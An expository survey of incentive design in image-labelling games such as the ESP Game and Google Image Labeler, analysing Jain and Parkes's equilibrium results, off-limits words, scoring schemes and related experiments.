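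Low effort gives a player better chances whatever level of effort the partner chooses, and both players do best when they both choose it. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player's best choice leaves both of them worse off. Here the designer loses, having wanted more varied tags.

The gap adds up over a game. Suppose every word takes the same time to type and a pair that fails to match after two words immediately passes on the image. Two low-effort players then type an average of 1.33 words each per match, and two high-effort players type 1.60. The low-effort pair makes twelve matches in the time the high-effort pair makes ten.

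### Exchanging one dictionary for another

The proof that low effort is better turns a high-effort player's dictionary into a low-effort one. The player keeps any common words, discards the rare ones, and continues drawing until the dictionary is full of common words.

A player with "car" and "Ferrari" keeps "car" and draws a replacement for "Ferrari". The remaining common words are "red" (0.3) and "road" (0.2), so the new dictionary is "car, red" 60% of the time and "car, road" 40% of the time. A player with "car" and "red" already has two common words and changes nothing.

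The exchange never reduces the chance of a match at any point in the list. It replaces each discarded word with a more common one, which a partner who types common words first is more likely to have and to type early. For example, "car, Ferrari" fails against a partner with "red, road", but both of its replacements succeed.

A player who makes these exchanges ends up in the same position as one who chose low effort from the start. For example, a high-effort player draws the dictionary "car, red" directly 37.1% of the time, gets it by exchanging "car, Ferrari" another 6.7% of the time, and gets it by exchanging "red, Ferrari" another 5.1%. The total is 48.9%, exactly the chance at low effort. The chances match because drawing from all the words and skipping the rare ones is the same as drawing from only the common words, just as dealing from a full pack and skipping the hearts is the same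 as dealing from a pack without hearts.

So choosing low effort has the same effect as choosing high effort and then improving every dictionary that contains a rare word. The argument doesn't depend on the number of words or their exact frequencies. The 2008 version had three effort levels (low, medium and high), and in the 2013 version the lowest level is the best choice however many there are.

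That leaves open how narrow the players' range will be. If players in the example could limit themselves to the top two words, everyone would have "car" and "red", and every pair would match on "car" immediately. Jain and Parkes rule this out by assuming that even the low-effort range has more words than a dictionary. The model therefore explains why players move toward common words, but how far they move depends on the lowest effort level chosen for the model.

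### Effort without a cost

Jain and Parkes assume that neither effort level is a burden to the player, so their proof does not depend on players being lazy. In reality, rare words take longer to think of and usually take longer to type. Jain and Parkes note that including such a burden would only make low effort more attractive.

A keen player therefore has the same incentive as a lazy one. This is consistent with Huang and Fu's finding that points made people more careful, because the alternative to effort in their model was answering at random. In Jain and Parkes's model, a low-effort player still looks at the image and gives a correct word. Playing for points can make people more careful about being right but less inclined to be specific.

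The assumption that both kinds of player have equally long dictionaries is more questionable. A player who thinks harder might add "Ferrari" to "car" and "red" without dropping either. Typing an extra word at the end does not hurt the player's chances, so the disadvantage of high effort would then shrink or disappear.

But this would barely improve the tags, because the round ends with the first match, so a word at the end of the list becomes a tag only if no earlier word has matched. Two players who both thought of all four words and typed them in the usual order would match on "car" every time, and the designer would never find out that both had recognised the Ferrari.

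Even the high-effort players in the original example rarely produce the rare word. These are the chances of each word becoming the tag when both players type common words first:

| Tag | Both choose low effort | Both choose high effort |
|---|---|---|
| car | 63% | 51% |
| red | 24% | 23% |
| road | 13% | 11% |
| Ferrari | 0% | 3% |
| No match | 0% | 11% |

If the designer persuaded both players to choose high effort, about one round in 30 would produce "Ferrari", and about one in nine would produce nothing. To get many rare tags, the designer would also have to change the order in which players type their words. For some distributions, no fixed order makes high effort an equilibrium as long as players only want to match early. Jain and Parkes show this with an example in which the rare words are so rare that two players hardly ever think of the same one.

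### Relevant words and common words

Jain and Parkes assume that every word in their model is relevant to the image. They give the example of a Victorian house, for which "building" and "Victorian house" are both correct, although the second is more descriptive. Players can choose a less descriptive word but never a wrong one, so the model can't explain why the tags are accurate.

The proofs depend only on some words being more frequent than others, not on the words being relevant to the image. If players habitually typed "a" for every image, "a" would be the most frequent word, and the same theorems would imply that players should type it first.

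The definition of "frequent" also matters, and Jain and Parkes changed theirs between papers. In the 2008 paper, a word's frequency is how often people would mention it if each had to give a few words for the image. In the 2009 paper, each person gives only one word. In the 2013 paper, frequency is how common the word is in English, compared with the other words that fit the image.

These definitions can give different rankings. "Red" is a much more common English word than "Ferrari", but many people shown a picture of a red Ferrari and asked for one word might well say "Ferrari". It would then top the ranking, and low-effort players would type it first. The theorems apply to any of the three definitions, so they don't show which one describes the players. They directly predict generic tags only under the 2013 definition. Under the other two, they predict the most popular description of the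 image, which may be specific.

The early tags include both words that are common in English and rarer ones. Players agreed on "man" and "picture", but also on "Witherspoon", presumably because it was one of the first words many of them thought of when they saw the actress.

### Whether players share a ranking

The players need to rank the words by frequency in the same order, but they can disagree about the exact frequencies. If their universes differ, Jain and Parkes apply the results to the words in both, because a word outside the partner's universe can't produce a match.

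Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, tested whether people use word frequency to coordinate. They paid pairs of people ten pence each time both picked the same word from a list of three countries or three food ingredients. They measured frequency by how often each word appears in books published after 2000.

In the first experiment, 91 US residents chose the most frequent word 45% of the time, the middle one 39% and the least frequent 15%. Two randomly chosen players would have matched 57% of the time on countries and 49% on ingredients, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random.

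People might pick common words because they are familiar, without thinking about their partner. To check this, Sontuoso and Bhatia gave the same lists of countries to a new group and asked some of them to pick any word they liked, with no partner and no reward for matching. These people chose the most frequent word 48% of the time, about as often as those trying to match (46%), but they chose the least frequent word more often (13% versus 6%).

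The incentive to match led people to drop the rarest word, but it didn't make them choose the most common one more often. All three words were on the screen, so people can't have dropped the rarest because they failed to think of it. This fits the choice of low effort in Jain and Parkes's model better than it fits the order of typing.

Sontuoso and Bhatia's third experiment bears most directly on the shared ranking. They recruited 40 people in the United States and 40 in Britain, and used lists on which the most frequent word differs between the two countries. Of "paprika", "curry" and "chili", for example, "chili" is the most frequent in American books and "curry" in British ones. People who knew that their partner lived in the same country chose their own country's most frequent word 50% of the time. The figure was 42% for those who knew nothing about their partner and 30.5%, close to chance,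 for those who knew that their partner lived in the other country.

People rely on a shared ranking, but less so when they doubt that their partner shares it. ESP Game players, like the participants who knew nothing about their partner, have little basis for such trust, so one would expect them to favour words that are common everywhere over words that are common only where they live. They will probably follow the model less closely than this, since people in the experiments often chose the middle word and tended to choose whichever word was listed first.

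### Learning about the partner

Jain and Parkes also assume that players choose their effort level and the order in which they type words before they start on an image, and then stick to them. Their reason is that during a round a player learns only that no match has occurred yet, which could mean that the partner is typing rare words or just different common ones.

The four-word example shows this. Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to have chosen low or high effort, starts with "car", and learns that the partner started with a different word. The first words differ 21% of the time with a low-effort partner and 28% of the time with a high-effort one, so the player's estimate that the partner chose high effort should rise only from 50% to 58%. A larger rise wouldn't matter much, because low effort is the best reply to both kinds of partner.

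Players get one other piece of information during a round, a message that appears when their partner presses the button to pass. The message suggests that the partner has run out of ideas, but it doesn't show what they have tried.

A match is more informative, because it shows the player a word that the partner typed. In the example, a match on "Ferrari" would prove that the partner had chosen high effort. The two players stay together for up to 15 images, so they could adjust to each other, and they carry what they learn into games with other partners. The model covers only a single image, so it leaves out this learning. Jain and Parkes thought players were more likely to change strategy after a match than in the middle of an image, and suggested using the game's data to test this.

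## What banning earlier tags achieves

Von Ahn and Dabbish tried to get players past the common words by banning each word once players had agreed on it. An image enters the ESP Game with no off-limits words. If the first pair matches on "purse", the next pair sees "purse" listed as off-limits. If they then agree on "bag", the third pair has two off-limits words. The screen shows up to six. If the confirmation threshold is more than one pair, a word goes off-limits only after enough pairs have agreed on it to make it a tag.

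The ban also covers singulars, plurals and longer phrases, so players can't get around a ban on "purse" by typing "purses" or "brown purse". They can still type synonyms such as "handbag".

Each new tag makes an image harder to agree on. When matching becomes tedious and pairs keep passing on an image, the game retires it, which may happen long before players have used all the specific words that fit it. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to bring retired images back after several months, because language and opinions change. Their example was a picture of Michael Jackson, which players might once have tagged "superstar" and twenty years later "criminal".

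### From general words to specific ones

The designers expected the ban to push players from general words toward more specific ones. Jain and Parkes's results suggest how this could happen, although their 2008 model has no off-limits words, as Steinmayr, Wieser and colleagues (2011) point out in *Karido*. In the red Ferrari example, players always choose the most common word still allowed. They start with "car", then move to "red" and "road" as each earlier word becomes off-limits. In the fourth round only "Ferrari" remains, so the designer gets the rare word without players changing their strategy.

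Many of the words that fit a picture of a Ferrari are more common than "Ferrari". Weber and colleagues give the example of an oak, for which "tree", "leaves" and "green" are all likelier matches than "oak". Banning "tree" leaves the other two available, so players may switch to another common word before they try a more specific one.

Weber and colleagues found signs of this in tags from the Google Image Labeler, which also used off-limits words. In a collection of about 14,500 images, 496 were tagged "guy", and 81% of those were also tagged "man". Of the 85 images tagged "clouds", 68% were also tagged "sky". Colours made up more than 10% of the off-limits words, and "black" alone accounted for 3.3% of all tags.

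"Guy" is no more specific than "man". If "man" came first, as it probably did on most of these images, banning it led the next pair to agree on another word for the same thing. "Clouds" is more specific than "sky", but an image already tagged "clouds" gains little from "sky". Weber and colleagues didn't think any of these tags were wrong, but they doubted that a person was needed to supply them.

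### Predicting the next tag

To test this, they built a model that predicts an image's next tag from its off-limits words alone. It is a naive Bayes model, a standard way of combining several pieces of evidence, and one that Weber had already used to suggest tags on the photo-sharing site Flickr. For a possible next tag t and a set of off-limits words T, it calculates

P(t is next | T) = P(t) × Π P(s | t) / C.

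P(t) is the share of all tags that are t, so common words start with an advantage. P(s | t) is the share of tag sets containing t in which the off-limits word s came before t. The model multiplies these shares for all the off-limits words, and C scales the results so that the probabilities of all possible tags add to 1.

The model is "naive" because it treats each off-limits word as independent evidence. It counts "car" and "vehicle" as two separate clues, although the second adds little to the first. Also, if an off-limits word never appeared with a particular tag in the data, that single zero would rule the tag out. Weber and colleagues therefore replaced each P(s | t) with a weighted average of P(s | t), weighted 15%, and the share of all tag sets that contain s, weighted 85%.

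Suppose, using made-up numbers, that "man" is six times as common a tag as "clouds", and that the image has one off-limits word, "sky". "Sky" comes before "clouds" in 60% of the tag sets containing "clouds", but before "man" in only 2% of those containing "man". It appears in 5% of all tag sets. Giving the first two percentages a weight of 0.15 and the overall percentage a weight of 0.85 produces 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.1325 for "clouds" and 0.0455 for "man". Seeing "sky" therefore multiplies the odds of "clouds" over "man" by 2.9, but "man" is still the better guess because it is six times as common. If a second off-limits word, such as "sun", has the same pattern, the factor rises to 8.5 and "clouds" becomes the better guess.

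### A partner that couldn't see the image

Weber and colleagues then had a program use this model to play the Google Image Labeler. It read the off-limits words, ignored the image, and typed the most likely tags in turn. They slowed it to one word every 4.4 seconds to make it play more like a person (people took 5.1 seconds). In one game, the off-limits words were "car" and "suv". The program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

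The program matched its human partner on 69% of 1,335 images, and on 81% of the 1,105 that had at least one off-limits word.

These results come from a test phase of 205 games, although the text also gives an average across 2,600 games. Steinmayr and colleagues put the total at over 400 games. At 6.5 images per game, 400 games would cover 2,600 images, so the 2,600 may be a count of images rather than games.

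The matching word was usually the second or third that the human partner had typed, so the program was typing what people tend to type early on. It wasn't relying on strange words, or on partners who had run out of ideas and were typing anything.

The program did badly on images without off-limits words, because it could only try the most common tags in the collection. It matched on about 26 of these 230 images, or one in nine. This estimate subtracts the roughly 895 matches on images with off-limits words from the roughly 921 total matches implied by the program's overall results. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

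Weber and colleagues conclude that players don't need to understand the image to agree on a tag. This is true only of images that already have tags, which had to come from someone who could see the image. Most of the images the program was given did have tags, since 83% had at least one off-limits word.

The program also depended on its partner more than the 81% suggests. It typed about four words per image, and only 17% of all its words matched. Some of the others may have been correct too, but the program could not identify which. A search engine that used all the program's guesses would have many more tags, but also many more mistakes, than one that used only those a person had confirmed. The human partner therefore helped by picking out words that fitted the picture, but added few that the program hadn't already guessed.

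### How much each tag adds

Weber and colleagues also measured, in bits, how predictable the tags were. If the model gives a word probability p, the word carries −log₂ p bits of information. A word with a probability of one half carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another, so a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten.

The collection contained 4,958 different words. If they had all been equally likely, each tag would have carried 12.3 bits. Some words are much more common than others, which brings the average down to 9.3 bits even if the model ignores the tags an image already has. When the model takes those tags into account, the averages are:

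| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags accepted for an image, in order | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Words typed by one player, in order | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 (fifth and later) |

Accepted tags become more predictable as an image goes through several rounds with different pairs (top row), while the words that one player types become less predictable within a single round (bottom row). These results are compatible because they describe different sequences of words.

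The list of banned words stays the same within a round. A player starts with an obvious word and, if it doesn't match their partner's, tries less obvious ones. The list grows from one round to the next, which gives the model more information. Each new pair starts with the most obvious word still allowed.

The four words for the red Ferrari can produce both patterns. Suppose the model knows their frequencies: "car" 0.4, "red" 0.3, "road" 0.2 and "Ferrari" 0.1. A player facing an image with no off-limits words types all four in that order. In the other case, four pairs in turn each match on one of them, and the word goes off-limits. The information in bits is:

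| | car | red | road | Ferrari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player types all four | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Four pairs each add one | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The tag "Ferrari" is most informative when a player types it in the first round, because three other words were likelier. By the fourth round those three words are banned and "Ferrari" is the only one left, so typing it gives no information.

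Banning a few words out of thousands makes the rest only slightly more predictable. Banning a word as common as "black" makes every other word more predictable by only 0.05 bits, but the fifth accepted tag was 1.7 bits more predictable than the first. Most of that increase must therefore come from associations between words, such as "sky" and "clouds".

A later tag can also be more specific than earlier ones and still add less information. "Shepherd" is a rarer word than "dog", but almost anyone could guess "shepherd" if an image already has the tags "dog" and "German". The ban may well have moved players toward rarer words, as von Ahn and Dabbish intended, but Weber and colleagues instead measured how much information a tag adds to the ones before it.

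By that measure, the information per tag declines fairly slowly. The fifth tag carries about four fifths as much as the first. Together, the first five carry 40.9 bits, compared with 46.5 if earlier tags had given no clue to later ones, so about 12% of the information was redundant. A better model would find more redundancy, because it would predict more of the tags.

A program could match on 81% of images even though the fifth tag still carried an average of 7.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 180, because such an average can include many words that are easy to guess. If half the tags had a probability of 1 in 8 (3 bits) and the other half 1 in 4,096 (12 bits), the average would also be 7.5 bits. The program also had several guesses, and it could match any word that its partner typed.

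Part of the rise in the bottom row of the first table may come from the images. Only players who hadn't yet matched typed a fifth word, so the later positions contain more images that people find hard to describe. A word can also score very well for being unpredictable without being useful, as "teapot" would for a picture of a dog.

### Off-limits words as a hint

A side effect of the ban is that players see the off-limits words and may take ideas from them. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) tested this in *Don't Look Here* with 40 volunteers, mostly from a high-tech company and a technical high school. They all played an ESP-type game with the same 15 images, each of which started with two or three off-limits words. Half the players saw these words, while the other half only got a warning if they typed one.

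The researchers used a measure based on WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, to score how close words were in meaning. In their examples, "dog" scores 0.83 with "puppy" and 0.16 with "pencil". The average similarity between players' words and the off-limits words was 0.21 when players could see the list and 0.18 when they couldn't. Each image's final tags, including the original off-limits words, were also closer to each other in meaning when players could see the list (0.24 compared with 0.17). So showing the list made the tags less varied, even though the ban is meant to make them more varied.

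The differences are small, and the test for the first one treated 572 sets of answers as independent although they came from only 40 people. Both groups had off-limits words, so the experiment measured the effect of showing the list, not of the ban as a whole. Tags collected under a ban could still be more varied than tags collected without one.

Bodoff and Vaknin offered two explanations. Seeing "dog" might bring "animal" to mind without the player noticing, which is called priming. Or players might choose "animal" deliberately, expecting a partner who sees the same list to think of it too. In further experiments, reported in *Priming Effects and Strategic Influences in Social Tagging* (2016), they found clear evidence of deliberate choice. They found no priming in the main experiment, but a follow-up suggested that priming depends on whether people use the earlier tags or only see them.

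The deliberate choice makes sense for a player who wants to match, because the two players share a short list of off-limits words as well as the image. If the image is hard to describe, the list may be better for coordinating. This could help explain the blind program's success, since it typed words related to the off-limits words and its human partners may have been doing the same. Weber and colleagues suggested hiding the list, which would remove the hint, and changing the scoring.

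### What players type when the obvious words are gone

ARTigo has versions of its matching game with and without off-limits words. Bry, Schemainda and Schefels (2015), in *A Gaming Ecosystem Crowdsourcing Deep Semantic Annotations*, compared the results in an online survey that 159 people completed. For each of three artworks, participants saw four frequent tags from the ordinary game and four from the version with off-limits words. They rated how important, how visible at first sight and how generic each tag was. These are the averages across the three artworks:

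| | Ordinary game | With off-limits words |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 72% | 39% |
| Visible at first sight | 82% | 42% |
| Generic | 62% | 41% |

(The published results list the last row as "specificity", but participants seem to have rated how generic the tags were.)

The ban produced less generic tags, as intended, but people also thought these tags mattered less. How much less generic they were varied a good deal among the three artworks, and on one the two sets were almost equally generic. The method of comparison also made a difference more likely. Bry and colleagues left out any word from the version with banned tags that players had also entered in the ordinary game, so they were comparing the most popular words with those that remained after removing the popular ones.

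They see the two versions as complementary, partly because a ban prevents the game from recording how often people choose each word. With a threshold of one, a mistaken tag is also banned as soon as one pair agrees on it, so later pairs can't confirm or outvote it.

A designer can also choose the off-limits words by hand instead of waiting for players to use up the obvious ones. Konkova, Göker and colleagues (2014), in *Social Tagging*, tried this in a small experiment with 20 images in each game. Ten postgraduates played for 20 minutes without restrictions, and another ten played for the same time with a list for each image that ruled out colours and visible objects. For one image, the off-limits words were "two", "woman", "women", "red", "blue" and "white". The researchers wanted more interpretive words, such as "happiness" or "victory", because they expected software to take over naming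 colours and objects.

The share of interpretive words rose from 63.6% to 90.8%. But players typed 354 different tags in the unrestricted game and only 250 in the restricted one, which works out at about 225 interpretive words without the ban and 227 with it. The ban removed most of the colours and objects but barely increased the number of interpretive words.

The same happened with the words that two players agreed on. Matches fell from 14% of the tags (about 50) to 10.4% (26). About half the matches in the unrestricted game were interpretive, compared with 22 of the 26 in the restricted one. So players agreed on about 25 interpretive words when they could type anything, and 22 when they couldn't name what the image showed.

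## Paying more for rarer words

A designer can award fewer points for a common word instead of banning it. Google did both in the Image Labeler. Every match originally earned the same number of points, but Google later awarded between 50 and 150, depending on how specific the word was. Goh and colleagues give the example of a photograph of Hillary Clinton, for which "man" or another generic word might earn 50 points and "clinton" much more. They add that the exact formula is unknown.

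Weber and colleagues saw many of these scores when their program played the game without using the images. Rarer words scored slightly higher on average, but the relationship was weak. When "car" and "suv" were off-limits, the program guessed "truck" and earned 120 points. Its matches averaged 104 points, slightly above the middle of Google's range, even though it was guessing the most predictable words it could.

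They also had the program play using two strategies. It typed either the word most likely to match or the word with the highest expected points, which is its chance of matching multiplied by its points. The first word was the same under both strategies in 95% of cases.

Google's range of 50 to 150 points was too narrow to make much difference. Suppose "tree" has a 30% chance of matching and earns 50 points, while "oak" has a 5% chance and earns 150. "Tree" is then worth 15 points on average and "oak" 7.5. A 150-point word has to be at least a third as likely to match as a 50-point word to be worth as much on average, and specific words are often much less likely than that. Players who didn't know the point values in advance had even less reason to try "oak".

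### When only the word matters

Jain and Parkes analyse what would happen if players cared only about how rare the matched word was. Players with these rare-words preferences would rather match on a rarer word than a more common one, however long it takes, and would rather match on any word than on none. Players with match-early preferences instead care about speed and not about the word.

When players prefer to match on rarer words, typing common words first is a mistake. Suppose a player has thought of "car" and "red" for the picture of the red Ferrari. If both players start with "car", they match immediately and lose the chance to match on "red", which they would have preferred. A player who starts with "red" keeps that chance and can still type "car" afterwards. Jain and Parkes prove that, whatever the partner does, a player who types common words first can do at least as well, and sometimes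 better, by swapping the first two words.

If both players have chosen the same effort level, typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium. A player's best result is a match on the rarest word that both have thought of, and two players who both go from rare to common will always match on that word. If their effort levels differ, a player can save for last any words that the partner can't have thought of.

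This equilibrium is also more robust than the one under the usual scoring. Typing common words first was best only on average, and a player who could see the partner's dictionary would sometimes have changed the order. With rare-words preferences, neither player would want to change even after seeing the other's dictionary. This result depends on the partner also typing rare words first, since a different order can be better against a partner who doesn't.

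The new order improves the tags even if players still choose low effort, meaning that they draw only from the most common relevant words. With the frequencies used so far ("car" 0.4, "red" 0.3, "road" 0.2 and "Ferrari" 0.1), two low-effort players would produce these tags:

| Tag | Common words first | Rare words first |
|---|---|---|
| car | 63% | 30% |
| red | 24% | 44% |
| road | 13% | 26% |
| Ferrari | 0% | 0% |

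"Road" becomes the tag twice as often as before, and "car" less than half as often. For any two dictionaries, the rare-first order leads to a tag at least as rare as the common-first order does. But "Ferrari" still never appears, because low-effort players don't think of it.

### How much a rare word has to pay

Low effort remains an equilibrium when players want rare words, however many points those words earn. A partner who has chosen low effort will never type "Ferrari", so a player who thinks of it wastes one of the two places in their dictionary.

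High effort is an equilibrium only if points rise steeply enough with a word's rarity. Against a high-effort partner, a high-effort player has a better chance of matching on "Ferrari" than a low-effort player, but a worse chance of matching at all. If "Ferrari" earned only slightly more points than "car", the player would lose more from the extra misses than they gained from the occasional rare match. Jain and Parkes show that for any word frequencies, some set of point values makes high effort an equilibrium.

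They show that this is guaranteed if, from each word to the next rarer one, the points rise by at least the same factor as the chance that a high-effort partner has thought of the word falls. With the frequencies above, that chance is 44% for "road" and 23% for "Ferrari", so "Ferrari" should earn at least 1.9 times as many points.

If the words follow Zipf's law, the designer can use a simpler rule and add the same number of points for each step down the frequency ranking. If the most common word is worth 50 points, the second is worth 100, the third 150 and the tenth 500. The tenth word is worth ten times as much as the first because it is a tenth as frequent.

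The table applies this rule to the four words, with their frequencies changed to fit Zipf's law. The third column gives the chance that a high-effort partner, who thinks of two words, has thought of this one:

| Word | Frequency | Partner has thought of it | Points | Chance × points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.48 | 79% | 50 | 39 |
| red | 0.24 | 54% | 100 | 54 |
| road | 0.16 | 38% | 150 | 57 |
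| Ferrari | 0.12 | 29% | 200 | 58 |

Frequency times points is 24 for every word, but players still prefer rarer words because their expected score is slightly higher. "Car" is twice as frequent as "red" and earns half the points, but it is less than twice as likely to be in the partner's dictionary, because a player can think of it only once.

By this standard, Google's rewards varied far too little for an image with many relevant words. The twentieth word would need to earn players 20 times as much as the first, but Google never gave more than three times as much.

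Jain and Parkes state the condition on word frequencies inconsistently. In the general form of Zipf's law, a word's frequency is proportional to 1/rankˢ, and s = 1 gives the version above. They require s to be at least 1 in the introduction, but at most 1 in the theorem and its proof. The second version must be right, because if s were 2, the tenth most common word would be a hundred times rarer than the most common one but earn only ten times the reward.

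The difference could matter in practice, because the exponent for English is very close to 1 and could be above or below it. At s = 1.1, the tenth word is about 12.6 times rarer than the first, and the theorem no longer guarantees that equal steps are enough. They may still be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also covers prices that rise much faster, at least doubling from each word to the next.

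### Which equilibrium players would choose

With equal steps, both low effort and high effort are equilibria. The players' average points per image, using the prices and frequencies in the last table and with everyone typing rare words first, are:

| | Partner chooses low effort | Partner chooses high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses low effort | 92.9 | 81.5 |
| Player chooses high effort | 81.5 | 85.8 |

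Each player does best by choosing the same effort level as the partner, as in the game of "wolf" and "dog". But the players earn more when both choose low effort (92.9) than when both choose high effort (85.8). A player does better with high effort only if the chance that the partner has also chosen it is above 73%. Players used to typing "car" have little reason to think the chance is that high.

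Increasing the points more steeply for rarer words would help. If the four words earned 50, 100, 200 and 400 points, two high-effort players would average 109.9 points and two low-effort players 103.9. High effort would then be the better choice as long as the chance of a high-effort partner was above 41%. But doubling soon produces absurd scores. On an image with 20 relevant words, the rarest would earn about half a million times as many points as the most common, and a single lucky match would decide the daily scoreboard.

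Higher rewards for rarer words make high effort a sensible choice, but not the only one. The designer would also have to convince players that others are trying for rare words, perhaps by telling them so or showing examples of rare matches.

### The clock and the ranking

Under rare-words preferences, players don't care about speed, but speed matters in a game with a time limit. With the original frequencies, two low-effort players match on the first word 67% of the time if they type common words first, but 50% of the time if they type rare words first. If every word takes equally long to type, the rare-first pair makes about eight matches in the time the other pair makes nine. Players who care about both points and time have to weigh one against the other, but Jain and Parkes analyse the two kinds of preference only separately.

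They suppose that the designer would give players enough time for each set of images that they would feel little time pressure. Google had instead shortened the round to 90 seconds. A slower game would produce fewer tags per hour and might be less fun.

The designer also needs to know which words are relevant to an image before ranking them, but finding those words is the purpose of the game. Jain and Parkes suggest ranking the words found so far by how common they are in English, awarding points by that ranking, and adding new words to it as players find them.

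For example, suppose an image has only the tag "car" when a pair matches on "Ferrari". "Ferrari" is the less common of the two words, so it ranks second and earns the pair 100 points. Later pairs add "red" and "road", which are more common in English than "Ferrari". "Ferrari" moves down to fourth place, and the game gives the original pair another 100 points. New words can only move "Ferrari" further down the ranking or leave it where it is, so the game never has to take points back.

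Jain and Parkes admit that not awarding all the points immediately is unsatisfying. A player deciding what to type would have to trust that the remaining points will come. The ranking would also depend on what players had entered. If a pair wrongly tagged the picture "dog", that word would count as another relevant word and raise the points for every rarer one.

### Paying for words that a program can't predict

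A word's rarity in English is also an imperfect measure of how much information it adds about an image. Weber and colleagues criticised Google's scores for giving too few points to words that are common in general but informative about the image. "Red" adds little to an image already tagged "sunset" and "sky", but more to one tagged "face" and "nose".

They proposed setting the points according to their prediction model, which estimates a word's probability from the tags the image already has. A word with probability p would earn points in proportion to −log₂ p, its information in bits. "Red" would then earn fewer points for the sunset than for the face. Weber and colleagues pointed out that any model that assigns probabilities to the next tag can set the scores, so the designer wouldn't need a complete list of relevant words.

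Under the proposal, the game could also tell players that their goal was to outwit the machine. If they agreed on an obvious word, it would award few points and display "Haha! I saw that coming!" An informative match would earn more points and the message "Oh, you caught me by surprise!"

But these rewards rise too slowly to change which word a player should type. In the data from Google's game, the first word a player typed carried 8.7 bits on average, and words typed fifth or later carried 11.7. The three extra bits mean the later words were about one-eighth as probable, but they would earn only a third more.

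The same problem arises with any set of words that are fairly hard to predict. If a word's predicted probability, p, is roughly the chance of a match, the word earns p × (−log₂ p) points on average. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 earns 3 points for a match and averages 0.38, while a word with a probability of 1 in 64 earns 6 points but averages only 0.09. The average rises with p until p reaches about 37%, so a player should still choose the most probable word unless its probability is above that level.

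Jain and Parkes describe another version of the idea from Weber and colleagues, in which the points are inversely proportional to the word's probability. The 1-in-8 word would then earn 8 points and the 1-in-64 word 64, so both would be worth one point on average. This is much closer to what the theory requires. Under Zipf's law, it is equivalent to equal steps, because a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. But the points depend heavily on the model's estimates for rare words, for which it has the least data. If the model estimates a word's probability at 1 in 6,400 when the true figure is 1 in 640, the game awards ten times too many points for it.

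Weber's team had not tested either scheme on players and left user studies to future work. *Designing Image Labeling Games For More Informative Tags* (Steinmayr, 2011) reports that Weber's team questioned whether players would change what they type in response to such scores. People who play for fun may not work out how many points each word is worth, and the program's 95% agreement shows that they would have gained almost nothing by doing so under Google's scoring.

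### Making common words slow or risky

Weber and colleagues had two other ideas that didn't involve giving different rewards for different words. One was to delay matches on common words, so "frigate bird" could match immediately, but "black" might not count until ten seconds had passed.

This rule relies on players caring about speed, whereas rare-words preferences require them to stop caring about it. The original ESP Game allowed an average of ten seconds per image, so waiting for "black" would take up all of that time. Players who couldn't think of a better word could still use it.

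The delay would also help when two players had both thought of "car" and "Ferrari" but typed "car" first. Normally the round would end on "car", but if "car" didn't count for ten seconds, they would match on "Ferrari" first. The delay would help much less if both players had only thought of common words, because they would match on whichever of those became active first, or wait.

The other idea was to hide the off-limits words and show players only how many there were. If both players typed the same hidden word, the match would score zero. Any other match would earn a fixed amount.

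Suppose "car" has a 70% chance of matching but a 90% chance of already being off-limits, so typing it scores only 7% of the time. "Ferrari" has a 20% chance of matching and a 5% chance of being off-limits, so it scores 19% of the time. A player should start with "Ferrari", even though every match earns the same number of points. On a new image with no hidden off-limits words, "car" would be the better choice, so the game would collect the obvious tags first and rarer ones later.

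The designer doesn't need to rank the words, because players guess for themselves what others have already typed. They will sometimes guess wrong, and Steinmayr objected that players would find it frustrating to lose a round for a reason they couldn't foresee. The severe penalty would also make them cautious about what they typed, so they would match less often and get more frustrated, and some would stop playing.

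Bodoff and Vaknin's experiment tested only part of this proposal. Hiding the list made the tags somewhat more varied, but players who typed an off-limits word lost a little time rather than the round. The experiment therefore gives some support to hiding the words, but doesn't show how people would respond to the penalty.

In Goh and colleagues' competitive game, players lost points for typing off-limits words, which they couldn't see. The matching game showed players the list. Players of the competitive game produced no more specific words than players of the matching game and twice as many general ones, which suggests that the risk of losing points didn't push people toward specific words.

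This experiment isn't a fair test of the proposal by Weber's team either, because the competing players didn't have to agree with anyone and gained more from being fast than from being careful. Still, the researchers asked all the students to be as specific as possible, and neither that request nor the threat of losing points produced many specific words.

### A third player who blocks words

In *KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009), a third player discourages obvious words. This "blocker" tries to stop a "couple" from matching. The blocker sees the image first and has seven seconds to type words that the couple may not use. The couple then have 30 seconds to agree on a word, without seeing the blocked list. According to Steinmayr, they lose five seconds for each blocked word they type. If they match in time, they gain points and the blocker loses some, and if they run out of time,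 the reverse happens.

The blocker does best by choosing the words that the couple are most likely to match on, so obvious words become risky without any model or ranking. The blocker needs only a good sense of what other people will type. The list of blocked words is new in every round, so the couple can't learn which words to avoid by playing the same image again.

The couple have a harder problem than in the ESP Game, because they need to be predictable to each other but not to the blocker. Suppose the only words are "car" and "red", the blocker can block one, and each member of the couple types one. If the couple always typed "car", the blocker would always block it. If all three choose at random, none of them can do better by changing alone, but the couple match on an allowed word only a quarter of the time. In the real game they can choose from many more words and keep trying, so they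 will succeed more often. But the example shows how a blocker can make the tags more varied while reducing the number of matches.

The small example also has no rare word, and adding one wouldn't necessarily help. If only one of the two players recognises the Ferrari, blocking "car" is more likely to lead them to "red" or "road". Steinmayr notes that Ho's team argued for more diverse tags without analysing the game's equilibrium, so it is still unclear how far players would move toward specific words.

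Ho and colleagues concluded from experiments on Mechanical Turk and a survey of 17 players that the game was fun and collected diverse tags efficiently. According to Goh and colleagues, the evaluation found a more varied set of words than in data from the ESP Game, with good precision and recall. Precision was the share of an image's tags that described it, judged by hand, so the extra variety didn't come from players typing nonsense.

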